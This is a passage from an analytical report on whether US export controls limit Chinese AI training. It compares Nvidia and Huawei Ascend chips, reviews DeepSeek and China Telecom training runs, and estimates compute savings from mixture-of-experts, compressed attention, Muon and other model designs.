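V3 is at the top of the 15–35% range that Denain and Wu assumed for Chinese pre-training runs. Their reasons for the low range include the H800's slower links and its lower memory bandwidth than the H100's, but the second reason seems to be a mistake. Gao and colleagues list 3.35 terabytes per second for the H800, the same figure that NVIDIA gives for the main version of the H100. Denain and Wu may have confused that version with a slower H100 card for ordinary servers, which has only 2 terabytes per second and also matches the 8-bit peak they used.

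Denain and Wu's range is still reasonable for less experienced labs. A run like V3's that did not overlap computation with communication between chips would reach about 17% utilization, near the bottom of that range. The range therefore reflects differences in engineering skill more than a fixed limit of the chip. For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu assumed a lower range, 5–20% in their main text, because generating text uses so little of a chip's arithmetic capacity.

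### Whether engineering defeated the controls

V3 is good evidence that the limit on links failed, because a Chinese lab trained a leading model on the permitted chip at about the utilization Nvidia gets from the banned one. By then, the US government had replaced the link limit with limits on arithmetic speed.

DeepSeek built its training software from scratch, and the 2.79 million chip-hours don't include earlier research and tests. Defenders of the controls can cite this added expense, but most of it arises only once. DeepSeek published its communication software, DeepEP, and Nvidia now includes it in its own training software. Other Chinese and American labs can use DeepEP without repeating the work.

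A stronger reply is that DeepSeek designed a network for up to 16,384 chips but installed just over 2,000, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints". Clever scheduling could keep the installed chips busy, but it couldn't make up for the roughly 14,000 that were missing.

Limits on arithmetic speed are also much harder to work around. Software can compensate for slow communication by running it at the same time as computation, but this doesn't help when computation itself is the bottleneck. Even if an H20 never paused and used 8-bit numbers throughout, it would perform 296 trillion operations per second, fewer than DeepSeek actually got from each H800. At V3's utilization, the same pre-training would take 17.8 million chip-hours on H20s, or almost a year on 2,048 chips, compared with 54 days on the same number of H800s. At the rental prices Yan and colleagues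 used, it would cost 2.3 times as much as on H800s, or 3.1 times as much with the lower efficiency they measured.

A lab can make up for slow chips by using more of them, if it can get them. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites estimates that about a million Nvidia chips legally reached China in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s. If all of them had been H20s, their combined peak speed would have equalled about 150,000 H100s. That is enough for many training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's, but the chips belonged to many companies, which also needed them to run models for users.

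Reinforcement learning offers another partial way around the speed limit. A lab can use H20s to generate the model's attempts at problems and keep its faster chips for training. The more of its computing a lab spends on reinforcement learning, the less the H20's slow arithmetic holds it back. The 2023 rule left this gap open. The licence requirement of April 2025 targeted memory bandwidth and links between chips, the features that make the H20 good at this work.

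Labs outside China have moved on to faster chips. In Nvidia's tests, V3 trained at 1,048 trillion FLOP/s per chip on the GB200 and 1,233 trillion on the GB300, both from the Blackwell generation, or roughly three times what DeepSeek got from its H800s. Part of the gain comes from better links, since up to 72 of these chips share one fast connection. Before any optimization, expert traffic takes about 20% of the training time on such a system, compared with 40–60% on H100s. Chinese labs that cannot buy Blackwell chips are therefore again at a disadvantage in links as well as in speed, even though the 2022 limit on links may have failed.

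Beijing's decisions suggest that training chips are scarce. Chinese officials were preparing in July 2026 to allow limited purchases of the H200, despite their push for domestic processors. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck".

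## Training on Huawei chips

Chinese labs that cannot get enough Nvidia chips can turn to domestic ones, especially Huawei's Ascend line. An Ascend chip may take longer than an Nvidia chip for the same operations, and labs must adapt software written for Nvidia chips before it works well on Ascend. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported in June that Chinese chipmakers were succeeding at running models but struggling with training them, which is far more complex.

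### Speed, memory and price

The table combines figures from Epoch AI's September 2026 comparison with older figures from Blablová and Rahman. The B300's 8-bit speed is assumed to be twice its 16-bit speed, as on the H100.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 376 | – | – | 1.6 | about $16,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 752 | none | none | 3.2 | about $26,000 |
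| Ascend 950PR | – | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.6 | – |
| Ascend 950DT | – | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4.0 | about $20,000 (assumed) |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 3.35 | $44,000 at launch |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,500 | about 5,000 | 13,500 | 8.0 | about $40,000 |

Huawei's gap with Nvidia depends on the number format used in training. The 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has three quarters of the speed of Nvidia's H100 on 16-bit numbers. But it has no native 8-bit arithmetic, so for a lab that trains mostly in 8 bits, as DeepSeek did with V3, the H100 is 2.6 times as fast as the 910C instead of 1.3 times.

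The Ascend 950, new in 2026, handles 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Its 8-bit speed is half the H100's, and the B300 is about five times as fast as the 950 in 8 bits and 6.75 times as fast in 4 bits. If the 950 does 16-bit arithmetic at half its 8-bit speed, it is slower in that format than the 910C, the chip it replaces. Its two processor dies are also smaller, at about 400 square millimetres each instead of 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to improve yield, the share of dies that work, because large dies are more likely to contain a defect. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, while the 950 depends much more on China's SMIC.

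Slower chips can still be good value. Blablová and Rahman found that Huawei's 910B was about a third as fast as Nvidia's H100 and cost about a third as much, so both delivered about 22 billion 16-bit operations per second per dollar. They put the 910C at 29 billion. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit speed per dollar as Huawei's 950DT, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

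Those prices apply to buyers who can get either chip. Late in 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than $100,000 per chip for H200 servers, or less than 20 billion 8-bit operations per second per dollar. The 950DT offers 50 billion at $20,000, and 25 billion even if including its share of the server's cost doubles the price. The export controls have therefore made the Huawei chip the cheaper way to buy computing power in China, at least on paper and for a lab that can get the chips delivered.

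The cost of an hour also depends on how long a chip stays useful, and little public evidence shows how long Ascend chips last in heavy use. A $20,000 chip costs 57 cents an hour if the owner writes it off over four years of constant use, and $1.14 if it lasts only two. A $40,000 B300 written off over four years also costs $1.14 an hour. Scarcity may keep Ascend chips in service longer than their speed would justify elsewhere, as it has with Nvidia's old A100s.

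### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It based the estimate on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because a shortage of it limits how many chips Huawei can finish.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
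| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Each 950 counts as about half an H100 and each 910C as about three quarters, which brings Huawei's total to about 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's, or about what Nvidia produces in two weeks. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share is at most 6%.

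The smuggling estimate is the weakest part. Epoch AI took the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory, counted everything above the normal level as sales of smuggled HBM, and converted that revenue to an amount of memory at $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result "highly speculative". But the 80,000 chips that depend on memory smuggled in 2026 are about 5% of the total, so even a large error would hardly change the comparison with Nvidia.

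The stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) matters more. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before the US export control of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. The 910Cs that depend on foreign memory make up more than a third of that year's computing capacity. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

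That projection leaves out chips with slower memory, such as the 950PR. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing prompts, but it might also be useful for pre-training, which depends little on memory bandwidth. Its memory is slow in absolute terms, but relative to computing speed it is nearly as fast as the H100's. The 950PR can perform 625 8-bit operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, and the H100 can perform about 590.

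More memory alone will not let Huawei catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei, and that this ratio will fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing per gigabyte will grow from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC. Huawei's chips will therefore probably trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

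The year's output of 880,000 H100-equivalents would be plenty for a single training run. At 35% utilization, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four days. But Huawei has many customers, most of whom also need chips to serve their users. The output is also smaller than the roughly one million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to be renting abroad at the end of 2026. If the new American rule ended those rentals, Huawei would need more than a year at its 2026 rate to replace them.

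### Joining many weak chips together

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 910Cs in 16 racks with optical links, and each chip can send 400 gigabytes per second to the others. An H100 can send about 450 to the other chips in its eight-chip server (Nvidia's figure of 900 counts both directions). The connections between V3's servers carried 50 gigabytes per second for each chip, so a model whose experts are spread over dozens of chips has much faster connections on a CloudMatrix.

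Nvidia's competing system connects 72 chips and, with B300s, reaches about 180 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. Huawei's CloudMatrix reaches 289 quadrillion, but it uses more than five times as many chips to get 1.6 times the speed. At 700 watts for a 910C and 1,200 for a B300, the chips draw about 270 kilowatts in Huawei's system and 86 in Nvidia's, so Huawei's uses nearly twice as much energy per operation. The CloudMatrix's optical links and extra switches also use power and add parts that can fail.

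At the earlier example's assumed rate of one fault per 50,000 chip-hours, a run on 8,192 chips stops about every six hours. The cluster loses a third of its time if finding the fault and restarting takes three hours, but under 3% if it takes ten minutes. A lab with slow chips therefore has to put more work into detecting faults and saving its progress than a lab that can do the same training with a fifth of the chips.

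Communication speed between chips is also less uniform in larger systems than in small ones. Huawei planned to ship a system of 8,192 Ascend 950s in the last quarter of 2026, with a combined peak speed equal to about 4,100 H100s. Huawei can't build a network in which that many chips all communicate at full speed, so it connects them in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system. Each chip can send a terabyte per second into the network, but traffic to distant chips passes through shared links that may be congested. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well this works.

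### Pre-training on Ascend

Of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, over 90% were trained on Western hardware, according to Blablová and Rahman. The first Chinese language model reportedly trained entirely on domestic chips was Spark 3.5, from the speech-recognition company iFLYTEK, in January 2024.

Huawei provided the first detailed evidence of large-scale training on its chips in April 2025, when it described Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, all of them active for every token. Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips and reported utilization of about 50%. By the rule of six, the training took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times as much as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. Deep models like this one are prone to loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the prediction error that can ruin a run. To prevent them, Huawei's engineers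 changed how the model rescales numbers between layers.

A month later, Huawei followed with Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, of which 39 billion are active. Huawei trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips and raised utilization from 18.9% to 30%. That is below Pangu Ultra's 50%, but mixture-of-experts models also have lower utilization than dense models on Nvidia chips, so the gap does not indicate a problem specific to Ascend.

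Both runs show that Huawei can train large models on its own Ascend chips. The runs are weaker evidence that other labs can do the same, because Huawei's engineers know the hardware and can change the low-level software themselves.

The best evidence from a Huawei customer is a model by the state-owned operator China Telecom. In *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), its Xingchen AGI Lab describes pre-training a model with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, on 8,192 910Cs. The released version ranked third for both coding and agent tasks in the November edition of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark suite, according to *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

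China Telecom's engineers chose the model's shape to suit the chip. The 910C is fast at multiplying matrices but relatively slow at other arithmetic and at reading memory. Each layer adds some of this slower work, so the lab built 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrow ones, which raised training throughput by about 10%.

China Telecom's engineers also changed how they spread the model over the chips. In the usual method, pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds some of the layers and waits for the group before it. The engineers instead split every layer's parameters among chips joined by fast links, and each chip collects the other pieces just before it needs them. Only the adjustments to the parameters cross the slower links between groups. In a test on 1,024 chips with very long texts, this change cut the time per training step from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds. Removing duplicated work in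 the parameter updates cut it to 28.9 seconds, and freeing memory earlier cut it to 24.5.

Keeping background programs off the CPUs that direct the Ascend chips raised throughput by 1–2% on 512 chips and by 5–10% on 8,192. The gain was greater on the larger cluster because one delayed machine holds up all the others.

*TeleChat to Xing4* gives no utilization figure for the whole run. In a livestream reported by 量子位, China Telecom's team said the 910C had started at 60% of the efficiency of an equally powerful Nvidia system and had reached 93%. If the Nvidia system reached 35–40% utilization, the 910C would reach 33–37%. The 15–30% gain that 量子位 attributes to the new training system and the 10% gain from the wider layers would together raise the 60% only to 76–86%. Further tuning may explain the rest. The team also said its cluster was available more than 96% of the time and that recovery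 from faults now took minutes instead of three hours.

China Telecom does not say how many tokens it used, so the run may have been fairly small. Training on 15 trillion tokens would have taken 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of what V3's pre-training took. At 35% utilization, 8,192 910Cs would have needed about eight days, or about 16 if China Telecom counts each of the 910C's two processor dies as a card, as some Ascend software does.

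The lab is now training a trillion-parameter model and has run into faults that never appeared in its 285-billion-parameter model. At one point the larger model had a lower prediction error than the smaller one but did worse on benchmarks. The engineers traced this to tiny differences between the calculations in training and those in use, which had not caused problems in the smaller model, and had to align the two sets of calculations layer by layer. Data that had caused no trouble before also made the larger model's error jump.

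There are several other claims of training on domestic chips, most of them harder to assess:

- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image model, entirely on Ascend chips, according to eWEEK's *China’s Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* (2026).
- According to *GLM-5*, a blog post that credits Reuters, Z.ai did the same with its language model GLM-5. With 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens, that would be 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice V3's pre-training and a major result. But a second-hand statement is thin support for it, and Denain and Wu assumed Nvidia's H800 when they estimated Z.ai's training costs.
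- The developers of *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a model that interprets and generates images, trained it entirely on Ascend chips and found that the memory of each chip was the main constraint.

Shen's *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (2026) describes labs' attempts to move the earlier phases of training to domestic chips as experiments. These attempts should become cheaper as companies share their work. In September, Huawei released its pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning code for openPangu-2.0, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026).

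### Post-training DeepSeek-V4

The most detailed measurements of a very large model on Ascend come from post-training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 910Cs in CloudMatrix systems. The team raised utilization from 11.67% with the publicly available recipe to 34.22%. Both figures are for V4-Pro, although the team used the smaller V4-Flash for most of its experiments on training data. The cluster had about 1,000 chips if this is the project that *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) described in June, citing the Shenzhen government.

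The team attributed 52% of the training time to communication. Expert traffic, the main obstacle for V3 on H800s, accounted for less than 8%, which is consistent with the CloudMatrix's fast links. Most of the communication came from splitting single layers among chips and from passing results between groups of layers. The team had to split the model this finely because each processor die has only 64 gigabytes of memory. It also lacked the memory to use a schedule related to DeepSeek's DualPipe, which needs two parts of the model on each chip.

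The chips also did some of the arithmetic inefficiently. Large matrix multiplications kept the matrix units busy over 90% of the time, but V4's attention mechanism, which reads only selected parts of a long text, left them mostly idle while the chip collected scattered data. One step of that mechanism took 17% of all computing time. A model design with fewer operations can therefore save much less time on a chip that handles such irregular work badly.

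To raise utilization, the team split the attention layers among fewer chips, moved some of the training data held for each parameter into the servers' ordinary memory, and combined many small operations into larger ones. It also used an AI agent to rewrite the slowest pieces of code.

Post-training uses the same forward and backward passes as pre-training, so the 34% is good evidence of how fast the 910C can train a model of this size, but much weaker evidence that a lab could pre-train one. The Shenzhen team started from parameters that DeepSeek had trained and used only about 10,000 examples in the final stage. Post-training also took only a tiny share of V3's chip-hours. In a short run on 1,000 chips, small numerical errors have little time to build up and there are few hardware faults. If the run fails, the lab can restart from the same parameters and lose little, whereas a failure in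 pre-training can waste weeks of work by thousands of chips.

### How many more chip-hours Ascend needs

If a lab could match the Shenzhen team's utilization in pre-training, a run the size of V3's would take about a third more chip-hours on 910Cs than DeepSeek needed on H800s.

| Chip | Achieved speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Chip-hours for V3's pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| H800, as DeepSeek used it | 343 | 2.7 million |
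| 910C at 34.22% | 257 | 3.5 million |
| 910C at 11.67% | 88 | 10.4 million |
| H20 at V3's utilization | 51 | 17.8 million |
| GB300, in Nvidia's tests | 1,233 | 0.7 million |

The 910C does this training run five times as fast as the H20 if the software is good, but takes almost four times as long as the H800 if it isn't. The lab's own engineering therefore matters more than the difference in peak speed between the 910C and the H800. Even a well-tuned 910C still needs almost five times as many hours as the newest Nvidia chips.

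A training run can cost less on Huawei's 910C than on Nvidia's H100 even if it takes more chip-hours. A 910C bought for $26,000 and written off over four years costs 74 cents an hour, so 3.5 million hours cost $2.6 million. An H100 bought at its launch price of $44,000 and written off over the same four years costs $1.25 an hour, and at the speed of DeepSeek's H800s the same run would cost $3.3 million. These estimates cover only the chips, not the work of adapting the software.

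AI tools are making it easier to write training software for Huawei's chips. In *ForgeTrain*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the same billion-parameter model on Nvidia H100s and Huawei Ascend 910s. With standard software, utilization was 48.5% on the H100s and 40.2% on the Ascends. They then had an AI agent write new training software for each chip from scratch, which raised utilization to 50.8% and 46.4%. Utilization on the Ascends went from 17% below that of the H100s to 9% below. The agent needed 12 to 20 rounds of revision to beat the standard software on most H100 tests but only three to five on Ascend, which suggests that Huawei's software still had easy improvements left.

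These tests used only two chips at a time, but most difficulties appear in large clusters. In a longer run of the same model on 32 Ascend chips, the standard software reached 33.6%.

### DeepSeek's failed run and the chips behind V4

Even an experienced lab can fail to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips. In 2025 DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on them. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI.

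In a report translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, the Chinese news site 36Kr also described a "relatively serious case of training failure" at DeepSeek in mid-2025. An insider told 36Kr that the company was adapting to new chips at the time and that its staff disagreed about the direction of training. Ascend may therefore have been only part of the cause. 36Kr attributes V4's late release to DeepSeek moving its training software from Nvidia to Ascend and changing how it made decisions.

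DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 without naming the chips it was trained on, although its V3 report had named the H800. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, Chris McGuire writes that American officials have asserted that DeepSeek used smuggled Nvidia Blackwells. Michael Horowitz calls this likely, but neither he nor McGuire gives evidence for it.

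ChinaTalk agrees that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips, though it states this as fact in one place and as probable in another. But it describes DeepSeek as limited to the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800, and that is hard to reconcile with training V4 on Blackwells. DeepSeek's silence doesn't settle the question, because the company would have reason to hide smuggled chips, but also to hide its use of legally owned Nvidia chips if Beijing was pressing it to use domestic ones.

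The known links between V4 and Huawei concern running the model. When V4 was released, Huawei confirmed that its systems could run it. DeepSeek said it expected to cut the price of V4-Pro once large systems of Ascend 950s shipped later in the year. DeepSeek also wrote much of V4's low-level code in a language that works on several makers' chips, which would make a later move to Ascend easier.

Whether DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwells or Hoppers, the model is not evidence that a leading lab can pre-train its best model on Ascend. If it used Blackwells, V4 is better evidence of smuggling than of how well a Chinese lab can do with the chips it may legally buy. If it used Hoppers, DeepSeek was still using a stock of Nvidia chips more than a year after its V3 run.

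## Model designs that need less computing

A lab that can't get more or faster chips can try to train its models with fewer operations. A design that reaches the same capability with half the operations helps the lab as much as doubling its chip-hours would. A lab that had to move a training run from H800s to H20s would need a design about 6.7 times as efficient to finish in the same number of chip-hours.

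### How researchers measure the saving

Researchers measure how much computing a new training recipe saves by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an older recipe's computing would have to increase to match the new one's performance. If the old recipe needs 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a score that the new one reaches with 2 × 10²⁴, the gain is 3.

Gains measured separately don't simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues combined improvements they had tested separately, the gain was 7.9, compared with 21.7 for the product of the separate gains. Gains also change with model size. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Rotary embeddings, which encode word order, gave a gain of 1.87 in the smaller model but only 1.35 in the larger one.

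### Mixtures of experts

The largest saving in computing in Chinese models probably comes from the mixture-of-experts design. DeepSeek has made its largest models steadily sparser, reducing the share of active parameters from 9% in V2 to 5.5% in V3 and 3% in V4-Pro.

The table gives the training operations per token that Zhao and colleagues calculated for texts of 4,096 tokens. In a dense model, every parameter is active for every token.

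| Model | Type | Parameters (billion) | Active (billion) | Training operations per token (billion FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Dense | 405 | 405 | 2,448 |
| Qwen 72B | Dense | 72 | 72 | 394 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | Mixture of experts | 236 | 21 | 155 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Mixture of experts | 671 | 37 | 250 |

V3 needed about a tenth of the operations per token of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with results that were as good or better. But the two labs also used different data and training methods, so the mixture-of-experts design can't account for the whole difference. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a roughly 11-fold gain from the same two models, but their figure compares chip-hours, so it also includes differences in chips, number formats and utilization.

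Other comparisons give smaller gains. According to Sanderson and colleagues, Google's Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model, trained about seven times as fast as a dense model with the same number of operations per token. An earlier DeepSeek model with 16 billion parameters matched the dense Llama 2 7B with 40% of the computing, a 2.5-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed the literature and adopted an estimate of twofold. For a large Chinese model, a gain anywhere from twofold to sevenfold is plausible.

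Counting operations understates the hardware the design needs, because inactive parameters still take up memory. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, V4-Pro would fill about 26 terabytes during training, the memory of 320 H100s, compared with 134 for V3. A mixture of experts therefore does less arithmetic but uses more memory and traffic between chips, which suits the H20.

Sparse models can also be harder to train. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) traces sudden jumps in the prediction error to extreme values in the expert layers. One remedy was to choose each token's experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters. This slowed training by about 20% while active, so the software switched it on only after a jump.

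### Compressed and sparse attention

To predict the next token, a model calculates how relevant each earlier token is, a step called attention. While generating an answer, it stores a set of numbers for each earlier token in a part of memory called the KV cache. As the text gets longer, the cache grows and each new token requires more comparisons.

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with V2 to compress the cache. For each layer, the model stores one short list of numbers, from which it can reconstruct the separate numbers that the layer's many parallel attention calculations need. Zhao and colleagues report that V3's cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 327 for the Qwen model and 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. A single user's conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore needs 7 gigabytes in V3 and 52 in Llama, and the latter is most of an H100's memory.

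MLA saves almost nothing in pre-training, when the model processes whole texts at once and doesn't need a cache. Similarly, Sanderson and colleagues report that multi-query attention, an older way of shrinking the cache, left training time about the same but made text generation 12 times as fast.

Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, which saves little computing on short texts. At six operations per parameter, V3's 37 billion active parameters account for 222 billion of its 250 billion operations per token, and attention accounts for most of the other 28 billion. Even if attention needed no computing, pre-training on texts of 4,096 tokens would take only a ninth fewer operations. On texts 16 times as long, though, V3's attention would take about 450 billion operations per token, twice as many as the rest of the model.

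A lab could easily reject sparse attention too early if it relied on small experiments like those by Sanderson and colleagues. Sparse attention almost doubled the computing that their 50-million-parameter model needed to reach a given prediction error, and it made almost no difference in their 110-million-parameter model. From published results on other models, the team estimated a 4.8- to 7-fold gain, but said that the main benefit came with very long texts.

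DeepSeek-V4 alternates between two kinds of compressed attention:

- In one kind of layer, the model merges the cache entries of every four tokens into one. A small scoring step then picks the most relevant merged entries, 1,024 of them in V4-Pro, and the model ignores the rest.
- In the other kind, the model merges every 128 tokens into one entry and looks at all of the merged entries. For a text of a million tokens, that leaves about 7,800.

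Both also look at the latest 128 tokens without compression. According to DeepSeek's V4 report, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needs when writing at the end of a million-token text. V3.2 already used sparse attention, so the reduction compared with V3 is larger. On short texts, V4-Pro needs about a third more operations per token than V3.2 because it has 49 billion active parameters instead of 37 billion.

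This design also saved computing in V4's pre-training, because DeepSeek used longer sequences. The smaller V4-Flash trained with full attention for the first trillion tokens. DeepSeek introduced sparse attention when the sequences reached 64,000 tokens and kept it for the rest of the 32 trillion training tokens. The saving is hard to calculate because each sequence contains several documents and V4 compares tokens only within the same document.

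### Muon and multi-token prediction

An optimizer is the rule that turns the errors from each batch into changes to the parameters. The usual one, AdamW, scales the change to each parameter separately, while Muon treats a whole matrix of parameters together. A few patterns tend to dominate the change to a matrix, and Muon evens out the strength of all the patterns so that the model also learns from the weaker ones. Muon also keeps one running average per parameter instead of AdamW's two, which saves memory.

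Moonshot AI used the Muon optimizer for its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 in 2025, after its researchers estimated that Muon needs about half as many operations as AdamW. DeepSeek used Muon for most of V4 and reports faster and more stable training, but gives no figure. Differences between optimizers can shrink once researchers tune the older one well. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which researchers nearly closed the gap between Adam, AdamW's predecessor, and a much simpler method long considered inferior.

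Multi-token prediction adds a small module that predicts the token after the next one. When the model generates text, it can check this prediction while producing the following token, and it skips a step if the prediction was right. Zhao and colleagues report that V3's predictions were right 80–90% of the time, which made generation 1.8 times as fast. The module adds a little computation per token during training, though DeepSeek says it also improves the model.

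| Design | Effect on pre-training | Effect on writing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 2–7 times fewer operations | Fewer operations, but more memory |
| MLA | Almost none | Cache 5–7 times smaller than in the two dense models |
| V4's hybrid attention | Small on short texts, large on long ones | 73% fewer operations than V3.2 at a million tokens |
| Muon | About half the operations, by Moonshot's estimate | None |
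| Multi-token prediction | Slightly more work per token | Up to 1.8 times as fast |

Much of this design work therefore reduces the computing needed to run models rather than to pre-train them. Some of it also reduces the computing needed for training, because in reinforcement learning the model must write many long answers.

### What V4 took to pre-train

DeepSeek's reports give each model's active parameters and training tokens, and multiplying their product by six gives roughly the number of operations used in pre-training. DeepSeek hasn't said which chips it used to train V4, so the chip-hours in the table assume the same speed per chip as its H800s reached when training V3.

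| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Pre-training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| H800 chip-hours at V3's speed | 2.7 million | 2.0 million | 7.9 million |

Training V4-Pro took almost three times as much computing as training V3, because DeepSeek used 2.2 times as many tokens and a third more active parameters. On the 2,048 H800s used for V3, the run would have lasted more than five months.

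V4-Flash is the better test of efficiency. In DeepSeek's own evaluation of the models before post-training, it beat V3.2, which is the same size as V3, on most benchmarks. Yet it took only three quarters of V3's pre-training compute, an efficiency gain of at least 1.3 times in the 16 months between the releases. That seems low for a lab famous for its efficiency, but the figure understates the gain because it leaves out the further training that turned V3 into V3.2, and because V4-Flash was the better model. DeepSeek also used much of the improvement to reduce the computing needed to run the model. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters instead of 37 billion, and DeepSeek made up for the smaller number by training it on twice as much text.

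A design that saves operations in reasoning may save much less when the model has to recall facts. On a benchmark of short factual questions, V4-Flash scored 30%, V3.2 28% and V4-Pro 55%.

### How fast recipes improve

The computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three or four each year, according to several well-known estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists Epoch AI's estimate that it halves every eight months (2.8-fold a year), Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and an estimate of about threefold a year based on the prices of open models.

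The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The published estimates of yearly efficiency gains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Most are based on past models whose training compute is uncertain, and some assume that all labs have equally good training methods at a given time. The essay's own best guess is tenfold because it includes post-training. Its 80% interval is 2-fold to 50-fold.

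Controlled experiments give lower rates. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public model recipe and one public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models from scratch using combinations of them. Better data gave a 12-fold gain over the period, and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together, they lowered the computing needed by a factor of 1.57 a year.

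These runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/300,000 of the computing used to pre-train V3. Patel and Han expect some gains to appear only at larger scales. They also suspect that large models benefit less from carefully filtered data, and argue that designs such as the mixture of experts are valuable mainly because they make very large runs possible. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, also credits data with most of the progress, but names MLA and Muon among the signs that design changes have begun to matter more.

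If data matters more than design, a lab's access to good text and expert labelling affects its training costs as much as its models' architecture does. Labs can also get data from a stronger model through distillation.

### Whether a better recipe can close a gap

A more efficient design that every lab can use reduces the computing each one needs without changing their relative positions. DeepSeek publishes its designs and much of its software, so American labs can adopt whatever works. American labs publish less about their own methods, but Epoch AI points out that ideas spread in both directions between labs with less computing and labs with more. To catch up through design alone, a Chinese lab would have to keep finding large efficiency gains that its rivals don't have, and rivals can soon adopt any that it publishes.

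Shared progress in efficiency lets a lab with fewer chips match a leader's present model later, though the leader will have a newer one by then. If the computing needed for a given result falls threefold a year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing could match that model in about two years. It would take about five years at the 1.57-fold rate from the small experiments, and one year at a tenfold rate.

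Some improvements favour labs with more chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training recipes improved by a factor of 3,360 between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. They attribute 88% of this, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run: the move from the LSTM to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may have been only about 20-fold.

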